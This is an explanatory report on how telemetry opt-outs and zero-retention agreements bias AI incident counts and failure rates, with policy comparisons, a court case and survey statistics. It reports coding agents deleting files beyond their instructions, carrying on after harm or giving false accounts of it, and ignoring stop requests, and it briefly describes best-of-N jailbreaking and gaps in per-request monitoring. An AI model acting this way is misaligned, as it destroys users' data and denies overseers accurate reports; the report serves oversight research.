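# Selection Bias in AI Incident Data When Users Can Opt Out of Telemetry

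## How an AI failure comes to be recorded

Companies that build AI systems, and the regulators who oversee them, are seldom present when a system fails or when somebody uses it to do harm. They learn about it afterwards from stored conversations, error logs, complaints and news stories. Data about a product's use or failures that goes back to its maker is called telemetry, and for AI systems it includes stored prompts and responses. Many people and organizations can opt out of having their data collected, and many have good reasons to. Users who opt out may differ from those who don't, which can skew counts of failures. The error that results when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones is called selection bias. Methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still new. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reviewed the field through three workshops and a literature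 survey and found repeated calls for more guidance, including on incident monitoring.

In a hypothetical case, a programmer at a bank asks a coding agent (an AI model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text) to clean up a test folder, and the agent also deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. Several US banks that run their own agents are now tightening the limits on what those agents can access, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

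The deletion also has a real counterpart. In September 2026 a developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project, an incident TechRadar covered in *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. According to the Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something"; InternetUA, 2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test environment contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files, and the cleanup followed them. The agent then wrote to the developer that it had broken something. Outsiders know this because the developer described it in a Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

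The provider is the company that develops the model and offers it, directly or through a cloud platform. A deployer is a firm that uses the model in its own work, as the bank does, or builds it into its own product. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, including through misuse, which is harmful use that a person intends. Misbehavior is a harmful or unauthorized action by the model that its user did not intend, such as the deletion at the bank. If the programmer had told the agent to delete those files to hide something, that would have been misuse, but the list of commands the agent ran could look exactly the same. Distinguishing the two requires the prompt, which may well contain customer data or proprietary code that a bank has good reason to keep private.

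The parties that might learn of the failure have different information about it. The programmer knows what she asked for and which permissions she gave the agent. The bank may have logs from its own machines. The provider knows how it built the system and, if it stores conversations, can look up the model's inputs and outputs. Little of this record exists if the bank has a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that providers and deployers keep complete activity logs for investigators, but accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible under such an agreement. A regulator learns what the bank or the provider passes on. Public databases, as Ezell and colleagues point out, rely on news articles and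 voluntary submissions, so they lack the logs that would explain why the agent did what it did.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an event must pass in sequence to appear in a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and fit with the database's scope.

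Before an AI failure can be recorded, someone has to notice the harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where a report showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in another 11%. Where a report made clear whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% stayed unaware. These figures probably overstate how often users notice harm, because a loss that nobody ever notices produces no public report. The only unnoticed cases in the sample are ones that security researchers found, typically silent thefts of credentials.

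Attribution means recognizing the harm as an AI failure. A colleague's mistake or a faulty backup script could equally explain missing files at a bank, and the programmer may blame one of those and investigate no further.

An event passes the recording filter only if a record of it is created and survives. What counts as worth recording depends partly on the organization's own rules. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who ran coding agents with the approval prompts switched off. Two of the agents issued commands that deleted tables on production database systems. The tables were temporary, the developers meant to rebuild them, and no production data was lost. The organization had timestamps for the commands but did not treat them as security incidents, since they were authorized and harmless. That is a defensible reading of its criteria, but it means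 that no count of incidents reflects a setup in which nothing separated temporary tables from critical ones.

The record must then reach someone who reports it. A bank that has restored its files has little to gain from disclosing the incident, and the law rarely requires it to. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act applies its incident-reporting duties to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and its definition of "serious incident" excludes many harms most people would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. An ordinary file deletion at a bank would probably not trigger any of these duties. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which drew 547 confirmed safety issues from GitHub, notes that even in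 public reports, people frequently omit the exact prompts, partly for privacy.

Capture depends on whether the people or software behind a database find the report. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 source channels and found 602 candidate events involving AI agents. After merging 115 duplicates, they had 487 records. One record describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025. Merging duplicates prevents an event from being counted twice, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how many events nobody disclosed.

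Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition. The AI Incident Database accepts both alleged harms and near harms. The OECD calls an event an "incident" only if it led to harm, and a "hazard" if it plausibly could have. So if the bank restores everything from a backup in ten minutes, the same event might be an incident in the first collection and a hazard in the second.

Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for their filters, so the rates below are invented. The example starts with 1,000 failures at customers whose conversations the provider stores and 1,000 at customers who have opted out of storage. Each rate is the share of cases reaching a filter that pass it, so multiplying the rates gives the share that pass every filter.

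| Filter | Pass rate, data stored | Left of 1,000 | Pass rate, opted out | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 90% | 900 |
| Attribution | 80% | 720 | 80% | 720 |
| Recording | 80% | 576 | 40% | 288 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 70% | 403 | 35% | 101 |
| Capture | 80% | 323 | 80% | 81 |
| Within scope | 90% | 290 | 90% | 73 |

For customers with stored data, each filter removes at most three in ten of the cases that reach it, but together the filters remove 710 of the 1,000 failures. For customers who opted out, the pass rate in the example is half as high at two of the filters, so a quarter as many cases remain at the end.

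A privacy choice mainly affects those two stages. It affects recording because the provider's copy of the conversation no longer exists, and disclosure because a provider cannot report what it does not have, which leaves the customer as the only party who can. (The customer's own logs may survive, which is why the example leaves 40% at the recording stage and not zero.) In the funnel, which describes how an event reaches a public database, someone notices a harm and then writes it down. But a provider that looks for trouble by searching stored conversations has the record first and detects the harm afterwards. For that provider, a missing record also means a missed detection, unless the customer complains.

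### What a count is made of

Suppose the number of recorded incidents goes up. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes at least three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance of being reported

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, and it is the denominator of a failure rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, writes that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or twice as much AI may be in use. The count alone is consistent with all of these explanations.

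Incident reports can increase even when AI systems fail less often. Suppose coding agents run a million sessions in the first year and fail in 10 of every 10,000. That makes 1,000 failures, and if one in ten leads to a report, 100 reports. In the second year, the agents fail in 8 of every 10,000 sessions, but people run two million sessions, so there are 1,600 failures. News coverage has also made users more willing to report failures, and one in eight now leads to a report. Reports therefore double to 200, even though the failure rate has fallen by a fifth.

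Something similar seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose by a factor of only 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. Over the same period, matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor, counted before the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. Someone who read only those entries would have thought the problem had grown sixfold or nearly tenfold, depending on the database.

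The estimate is rough. It applies figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the researchers' own uncertainty model gives only 59% weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell, 10% to the conclusion that harm per use was rising, and the rest to no conclusion. Its denominator also depends on a provider's knowledge of its own traffic, because the calculation starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

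Santoro singles out driverless cars as an exception because regulators can see both the crashes and the miles driven. For a coding agent, there is no obvious equivalent of a mile. One task can involve hundreds of commands, so the same agent's failure rate may be hundreds of times lower per command than per task. Santoro describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where dividing the harms by model outputs, clinical decisions or patient visits would give three different rates.

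### Under-counting and selection bias

A comparison between two groups can still be accurate when records are missing, as long as the same share is missing from each. Suppose individual programmers and banks each run a million agent sessions, with 1,000 failures among the individuals and 1,500 at the banks. If one failure in five leaves a record in both groups, the counts are 200 and 300. Both are far too low, but they still correctly show 50% more failures at the banks. This kind of under-counting matters a good deal to someone who needs the true total or is looking for rare events. If a certain kind of failure happens three times and each has a one-in-five chance of leaving a record, there is about an even chance that none is recorded.

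If the banks now opt out of storage, perhaps only one in 20 of their failures leaves a record, while the individuals stay at one in five. The counts would then be 200 for the individuals and 75 for the banks. The banks would look much safer, even though their failure rate is higher. This is selection bias, and collecting more data in the same way will not fix it, because ten times as many sessions would give 2,000 and 750, which is the same ratio.

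CDC, the US public health agency, advises in its guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance that a system that misses many cases can still track trends if the share it catches stays reasonably constant. Selection bias arises when reporting practices change over time or differ between places or health-care providers. The share caught must also be similar across kinds of event, as well as across groups of people. If wiped folders are usually discovered and leaked passwords usually are not, a count will understate leaked passwords relative to wiped folders, even if every customer shares the same data.

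Changes in data retention over time are easy to overlook. If half the banks on a platform move to zero data retention in the same year, the number of recorded failures drops even if no agent has improved. The CDC notes that investigators of a suspected outbreak often start by checking whether reporting has changed. A provider that sees a sudden fall in recorded failures could likewise start by checking which customers' conversations it no longer stores.

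## What opt-outs and zero-retention agreements hide

People often confuse four promises in privacy terms, so it takes care to work out whose conversations a provider no longer stores. A provider may promise not to train its models on a customer's data, not to store the data, not to let its staff read it, or not to scan it with software. A customer can have one of these promises without the others, and they affect safety monitoring differently.

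### Four promises

A promise not to train on data makes almost no difference to monitoring. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on data from its API (the interface through which a customer's own software calls a model) unless the customer opts in. But according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to enforce its rules, and these logs can include prompts and responses. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a commentary on both companies' terms, warns law firms, hospitals and banks that a company that promises not to train on their data may still keep it.

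Of these arrangements, only a zero-retention agreement removes records. Software can still check a request and block it while it is being processed, but once the reply is sent, neither software nor staff can review the conversation.

If the provider promises only that its staff will not read the data, its software can still search stored conversations, compare them and count what it finds. But the provider can't have a person open a flagged conversation to check whether the software was right. Anthropic makes a weaker version of this promise for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a retained conversation by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one that the automated systems have flagged, and a log records each time they do.

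A promise not to scan data with software is much harder to get. OpenAI and Anthropic both run automated checks even on customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Software has to read a conversation to scan it, wherever it is stored, so the company's systems may have access to a conversation even when no employee does. The dependable way to avoid the provider's scanning is to run a model on one's own machine.

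Suppose the bank whose coding agent deleted the wrong files complains to the provider. If the provider has promised only not to train on the bank's data, an engineer may be able to pull up the session. If it has promised that staff will not read the data, software can still search for the same run of commands in other customers' sessions. If it has stored nothing, it has only the bank's account and whatever logs the bank chooses to send.

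### Consumer accounts and ordinary business use

Providers usually have the most data to examine from consumer accounts. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat with its assistant, Claude, stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then deletes it from its storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, Anthropic may also keep a copy without identifying details for up to five years.

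Providers keep some chats longer than users want. When a classifier (a program that scores text for signs of prohibited use) flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. It also keeps the data attached to a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years, so a dissatisfied user who sends feedback leaves a much longer record than one who only deletes the chat. OpenAI has a similar policy for deleted ChatGPT chats, which it removes from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them.

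Opting out of training on Claude removes the five-year copy but leaves the chat history, flagged text, classifier scores and feedback in place. Anthropic describes the five-year copy as part of its training pipelines, so incident investigators might not have used it anyway. Deleting chats probably affects monitoring more than opting out of training does.

Businesses that call a model through an API leave shorter records. OpenAI normally deletes API data within 30 days but can keep it longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic also deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days. Its article *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the exceptions: services whose retention period the customer controls, such as file storage, separate agreements, enforcement of the usage policy, and legal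 duties. Anthropic keeps flagged text for two years and scores for seven, the same as for consumers. Products in which employees save and resume chats, such as Claude for Work, keep those chats until somebody deletes them.

Thirty days is enough to investigate a failure that someone notices at once, but it may be too short for one that surfaces later, as some of the file losses that Zhong and colleagues collected did. If the bank finds in week six that the agent removed some files, and no classifier flagged the session at the time, the standard API log has already expired and the provider knows no more than it would have under ZDR.

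OpenAI also offers approved customers a halfway arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. It keeps their content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs but still lets OpenAI store a conversation so that the customer's software can continue it later. A conversation can therefore stay on OpenAI's servers for 30 days without a copy reaching the logs used for safety monitoring.

### What survives under ZDR

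Both companies grant ZDR only to customers they approve, and only for some products. OpenAI's ZDR covers the main endpoints (API addresses) for text requests. It doesn't cover uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning or hosted agents, and OpenAI may keep content from these even when the customer has switched ZDR on. According to Anthropic's help page, its ZDR covers eligible APIs and the coding agent Claude Code, when a business uses Claude Code through the API or an enterprise plan, but not the ordinary chat product.

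A provider could easily have no stored records from the coding agent of a bank "with ZDR" but complete records from the chatbot its staff use to draft emails. Anyone counting the bank's failures from those records would see plenty of bad emails but miss any files the coding agent had deleted.

ZDR still leaves some monitoring in place for the products it covers. Software checks each request as it arrives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing checks for ZDR customers look at each interaction individually. Anthropic also keeps the results from its safety classifiers, without the text that produced them. Its agreements include a fairly broad exception that lets it store prompts and responses where it needs them to comply with the law or to combat misuse or harm.

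OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier finds a possible match, the company keeps the image for a person to review, whatever the customer's retention setting. US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

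(A few technical traces survive for a short time as well. OpenAI may hold encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and it writes some long-running responses to disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect them. Neither is of much use to an investigator.)

Providers also keep usage data under ZDR. OpenAI treats billing information and usage statistics as separate from customer content, and any provider has to know how much to charge. A provider can therefore know quite precisely how much its ZDR customers use a model but have very little idea how often the model fails them. Dividing recorded failures by total use then understates the failure rate. If half of all use is under ZDR and none of the failures there are recorded, the result is half the rate among the other customers.

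### What disappears

A provider can't re-examine conversations it never stored when its classifiers improve or its investigators learn what to look for. If it discovers in October that its coding agent sometimes follows folder shortcuts into live files, it can search for earlier cases only in the conversations it still has. A classifier score from September won't help with the rest if the classifier wasn't designed to detect that problem. Most safety checks would not flag, for example, a request to tidy a test folder followed by an ordinary delete command.

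Linking requests also becomes much harder. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A check that runs on one request at a time may block most of them without connecting them. The version that succeeds may do so because the check classifies it as harmless. Stored classifier results would help, since several hundred flags from one customer in an hour would stand out even without the text. They would help much less with an attack split into steps that each look innocent.

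OpenAI raises a similar concern about misbehavior, such as an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. A check on a single request can sometimes detect this. If a model stores nothing between requests, the customer's software has to resend the earlier conversation, so one request often contains a good deal of history. But the check covers only what the software resends, and it can't connect separate conversations or accounts.

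Opt-outs and zero-retention agreements also prevent human review of flagged requests, which does a lot of damage because serious misuse is rare and false alarms can far outnumber real cases. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are real misuse. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, producing about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 12 is genuine. If reviewers had the text, they could sort through the 1,090 flags in a few days. Without it, the provider has a count about eleven times the true number and no direct way to correct it, unless customers agree to share the flagged requests.

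In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both cited patterns across requests when they changed their terms for advanced models. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule, which it later said it would soften through a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI introduced automated checks called Private Safety Processing.

### Records that sit with another company

Many businesses reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. This can put records where the model's developer can't search them, even if it doesn't reduce their number. When Anthropic requires retention for a model, the records of customers who use Amazon Bedrock stay in Amazon's cloud, and those of customers on Google's Agent Platform stay in Google's. But Anthropic itself handles the retained data of customers who use Claude Platform on AWS, so it holds records for only some of the customers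 who use Claude through Amazon.

*Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) compares Salesforce's and Microsoft's AI assistants for businesses, using the vendors' own documentation and without testing the systems. Salesforce has agreements that require outside model providers such as OpenAI to discard each prompt after answering it. Salesforce's software also replaces names and identity numbers with placeholders before sending a prompt to them. Salesforce can still store the original prompt, the masked version, the model's output and a score for offensive content in the customer's account, and the customer decides how long to keep them.

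In that arrangement, the record of a failure may be better than anything the model provider would have had, but each customer sees only its own records. If an agent makes the same unusual mistake once at each of 40 companies, each company has a complete log of what looks like a one-off accident, and nobody can see that it happened 40 times.

### Models on the user's own machines

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. When a programmer runs the model on her own computer, no request has to leave the machine, and the developer gets no prompts, classifier results or billing data. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the model, but a single download might serve one student or a company with 10,000 employees. The developer therefore lacks both the number of failures and the amount of use it would need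 to calculate a failure rate.

The developer also cannot enforce a real-time check, because whoever runs the model can remove any safety filter that came with it. The owner of the machine may keep excellent logs, and a careful company probably will.

Open weights don't guarantee this degree of privacy. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep records like any other provider. Even when a model runs locally, the application built around it can send telemetry to the application's developer.

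### A court order to keep deleted chats

Retention terms describe what a company intends to do, and a court can overrule them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. The Times and other news organizations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI was still deleting some of them. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs. On May 13, however, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to keep, and store separately, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

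The order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and API customers without ZDR, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The court later clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. ZDR customers were unaffected because the order applied to logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had no logs for those customers.

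The extra data did not help safety monitoring, because OpenAI kept it in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add nothing. That argument works only if the deleted chats resemble the retained ones. Three days after the first order, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider in a second *Order*. She repeated a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. In that case, the deleted chats would be the ones that mattered. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place, ruling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing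 copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

The two sides then tried to answer this question of selection bias with data. OpenAI drafted a test and submitted it to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in a proposed order on conversation sampling (2025). The company would draw two random samples of five million rows each from US users' conversations. One sample would cover all conversations, and the other would exclude deleted chats and "temporary chats", a ChatGPT feature for conversations users don't want to save. OpenAI would then count how often the prompts in each sample mentioned the news organizations, their web domains or a paywall.

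The proposed comparison was weaker than it looks, because most of the "all conversations" sample would also be retained chats. Suppose that deleted and temporary chats make up 10% of the total and mention the news organizations twice as often as the rest. If the retained sample produced 500 matches, the "all conversations" sample would produce about 550. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such counts by about 30, so the court could easily have mistaken a difference of 50 for noise. If OpenAI had compared five million deleted or temporary chats directly with five million retained ones, the counts would have been about 1,000 and 500, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

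In August the parties agreed on a plan to sample millions of rows and give the news organizations counts of keyword matches, as Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI, news outlets get green light to proceed with chat sampling plan*. OpenAI carried out the plan, but the result is redacted in a later court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), so the public still doesn't know whether the deleted chats were different.

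The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered in October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of September 26, 2025. The company must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and must continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains listed by the news organizations. Even this archive of deleted chats is therefore selective and excludes most of Europe.

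In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it had destroyed billions of consumer chats and virtually all of its API logs. OpenAI replied that the organizations were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

### The arrangements compared

The table gives the usual terms at OpenAI and Anthropic. Legal duties can extend any of the periods for data that a company stores.

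| Arrangement | Records kept | Who can read them | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training allowed | Chats, feedback and classifier results; at Anthropic, also a de-identified training copy | The user, the provider's software, and staff within the provider's access rules | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; at Anthropic, training copy up to 5 years, flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
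| Consumer account, opted out of training | The same, without the training copy | The same | The same, without the 5-year copy |
| Standard business API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | The provider's software, and staff within its access rules | Usually up to 30 days; at Anthropic, flagged text up to 2 years and scores up to 7 |
| ZDR | Usage data; classifier results at Anthropic; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material at OpenAI | Human reviewers for the flagged images; no routine staff access to conversations | No fixed period published for the classifier results or the images |
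| Cloud platform | Depends on the platform and the customer's settings | The customer and, within its terms, the platform; often not the model's developer | Set by the platform or the customer; 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models under its June 2026 rule |
| Model on the user's own machine | Only what the user chooses to log | The machine's owner | As long as the owner likes |

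## When missing records distort a failure rate

A provider that divides its recorded failures by its recorded conversations gets the failure rate of the recorded conversations, which may differ from the rate for all conversations. The size of the error depends on both how many conversations are missing and how they differ from the recorded ones. The rate can therefore be nearly right when half the records are missing and badly wrong when only a twentieth are. Statisticians worked this out mainly for surveys, where some people don't answer, and the same arithmetic applies to users who opt out of telemetry.

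### Three kinds of missing data

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians now usually sort missing data into three cases based on his work. One of the three names, "missing completely at random", doesn't appear in his paper, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013).

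Records are *missing completely at random* if every record has the same chance of going missing. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A provider's equivalent would be a faulty server that loses one conversation in five, whoever the customer is and whatever the model did. The provider has fewer failures to study, but the failure rate among the remaining conversations is right on average.

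*Missing at random* is a confusing name, because some records can be much more likely to go missing than others, as long as characteristics the analyst knows about explain the difference. Suppose 60% of business conversations and 5% of consumer conversations go unstored, but within each group storage is unrelated to whether the model failed. A failure rate calculated from all the stored conversations will give consumers too much weight. The provider can correct this by calculating a rate for each group and weighting it by the group's share of total use, which it knows from its usage records.

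Records are *missing not at random* if, even among customers who look identical to the provider, the chance of a record going missing still depends on whether a failure occurred. Judge Wang's hypothetical ChatGPT user, who asks OpenAI to delete chats because of what is in them, is a clear case. This can also happen when nobody opts out because of a failure. For example, some banks might run old, tangled computer systems on which coding agents break things more often, and those banks might also be more likely to insist on ZDR. If the provider's customer records don't show which banks have such systems, then even among banks of the same size on the same plan, the unstored conversations would have a higher failure rate than the stored ones.

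Let Y be 1 if a conversation contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be everything the provider knows about the customer. The chance that a conversation is stored is constant in the faulty-server case, depends only on X in the business and consumer case, and depends on Y even among conversations with the same X in the case of the tangled systems.

The stored conversations cannot show which of the last two cases applies. A provider that looks at the banks it can see will find a certain failure rate, and that rate is equally consistent with the unseen banks doing the same, better or much worse. (The terms themselves also cause some trouble. Rubin's definition is about the records that happen to be missing from one dataset, while many later authors require the condition to hold for every dataset the same process could have produced. Seaman and colleagues describe two statisticians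 who disagreed over whether a dataset with nothing missing counts as "missing at random".)

### The size of the error

The error in an observed rate follows from a short piece of algebra, which Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, set out for people who don't answer surveys. Let m be the share of conversations the provider can't see. The true rate is a weighted average of the two groups:

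true rate = (1 − m) × seen rate + m × unseen rate

Subtracting both sides from the seen rate gives

seen rate − true rate = m × (seen rate − unseen rate)

So the error is the missing share times the difference between the groups. If either is zero, the observed rate is right.

A hypothetical platform has 100 million conversations, and the provider can't see 20% of them. The model fails in 1 of every 10,000 seen conversations and 5 of every 10,000 unseen ones. The error in the reported rate is 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8 per 10,000. The provider reports 1 failure per 10,000 when the true rate is 1.8, which is 44% too low. The 80 million seen conversations contain 8,000 failures and the 20 million unseen ones contain 10,000, so more than half of all failures occur in conversations the provider can't see.

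Groves and Couper illustrate the trade-off with a survey of spending on clothes, in which the people who answer spend $201 on average. If 40% of people don't answer and they spend an average of $228, the survey's average is $10.80 too low. If only 5% don't answer but they spend an average of $501, it is $15 too low, a larger error despite the much higher response rate.

The same formula gives the percentage error for other platforms:

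| Share of conversations unseen | Unseen group fails half as often | Twice as often | 5 times as often | 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% too high | 5% too low | 17% too low | 31% too low |
| 20% | 11% too high | 17% too low | 44% too low | 64% too low |
| 50% | 33% too high | 33% too low | 67% too low | 82% too low |

The "too high" column could describe real data. Organizations that demand ZDR may also have careful engineers and strict permissions. If their agents fail less often, leaving them out makes the model look worse than it is. The formula works whichever group fails more often, but we need evidence to know how the groups differ.

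Unlike a failure rate, a count of failures can only get smaller when people are left out, as Groves and Couper note for survey totals. The provider in the example has 8,000 of 18,000 failures on record, and its count would be too low even if the unseen customers were much more careful than the rest. A count is therefore useful as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues treat entries in the AI Incident Database this way in their study of chatbots and self-harm, because they could find no public source with complete data on the number of such conversations.

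### What 80 million conversations are worth

The observed rate in the example rests on 80 million conversations, which sounds like more than enough. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a way to work out how much information a large but selective dataset really contains. He rewrites the error as a product of three terms:

observed average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

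Here f is the share of the population on record, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the quantity varies from case to case. Meng calls the remaining term, ρ, the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being on record and the value of the quantity. It is close to zero in a random sample, and negative if failures are less likely than other conversations to be on record.

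The formula involves no assumptions about how the data came to be missing. It is the same error as before, written differently. For a yes-or-no outcome such as failure, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true rate. In the example:

- f is 0.8, so the middle term is √(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5.
- p is 0.00018, so σ is about 0.0134.
- The error is −0.00008, so ρ must be about −0.012.

A correlation of −0.012 can matter here, though most people would call it negligible, because the correlation can't get very large when failures are this rare. Even if every failure were in the unseen group, so that the provider recorded none, ρ would only be about −0.027.

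Meng then asks how big a truly random sample would have to be to have the same typical error. For large populations the answer is approximately

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

which in the example comes to 4 / 0.000142, or about 28,100. The 80 million conversations therefore estimate the failure rate about as well as 28,100 conversations picked at random from the whole platform. A sample of that size would contain about five failures. Anyone who has tried to estimate a rate from five events knows how shaky that is, since chance could easily have made it three or seven. A random sample of one million conversations, 1% of the platform, would contain about 180 failures and would typically be off by around 7%, compared with 44% for the 80 million.

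The two kinds of error also look different to the analyst. With five failures, the standard margin of error is very wide, so the analyst knows to be careful. With 8,000 failures, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.98 to 1.02 per 10,000, far from the true rate of 1.8. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes analysts more confident in a wrong estimate.

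Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He supposes that the polls together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, and that Trump supporters were 0.1 percentage points less likely than other voters to report a preference. With that difference, the 2.3 million answers are equivalent to a random sample of 400.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the recorded data alone. The provider's logs contain only recorded conversations, so there is no variation in recording to correlate with failure. Meng could estimate ρ for the election because the votes were eventually counted. A provider would need some outside measure of how often its model fails for the customers it can't see. Without one, it can still use the formula for what-if calculations, such as how large a difference between the groups would make a reported rate useless.

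### A false improvement

When customers move to ZDR, the reported failure rate can fall along with the number of reported failures. Suppose another platform has two groups of customers. Group A has 90 million conversations and a failure rate of 1 per 10,000. Group B, which gives its agents harder work, has 10 million conversations and a failure rate of 10 per 10,000. The provider stores every conversation, so it sees 19,000 failures in 100 million conversations and correctly reports a rate of 1.9 per 10,000.

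Half of group B then moves to ZDR. The provider now sees all of group A and half of group B, or 14,000 failures in 95 million conversations. The reported rate drops 22%, to about 1.47 per 10,000, although the model, the customers and the actual number of failures haven't changed.

This could mask a real deterioration. If the model also became 20% more likely to fail for everyone in the same year, the reported rate would be about 1.77, which would still look like a 7% improvement.

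Opt-outs can also inflate the reported rate. If half of group A opted out and group B stayed, the rate would rise to about 2.64, and the provider might spend months looking for a fault that doesn't exist. If the provider persuaded group B to come back from ZDR, or started to require storage, its reported rate would rise from 1.47 to 1.9. A company that extends its monitoring can expect its reported rate to get worse at first, which is awkward if regulators or journalists treat that rate as a safety score.

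A provider that calculated separate rates for A and B would avoid this error, because those rates stay at 1 and 10 throughout. But this works only if the provider knows which customers belong to which group, and if the half of B that left was typical of B. If the customers with the worst failures were the ones who left, the measured rate within B also falls, and the provider again sees a false improvement.

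### Can the data be too big for bias to matter?

In Meng's formula, the number of recorded conversations appears only as a share of the total. If the invented platform grew to a billion conversations, with 800 million on record and the same failure rates in each group, the effective sample size would still be about 28,100. This counts against OpenAI's argument in the New York Times case that tens of billions of stored chats made the deleted ones redundant.

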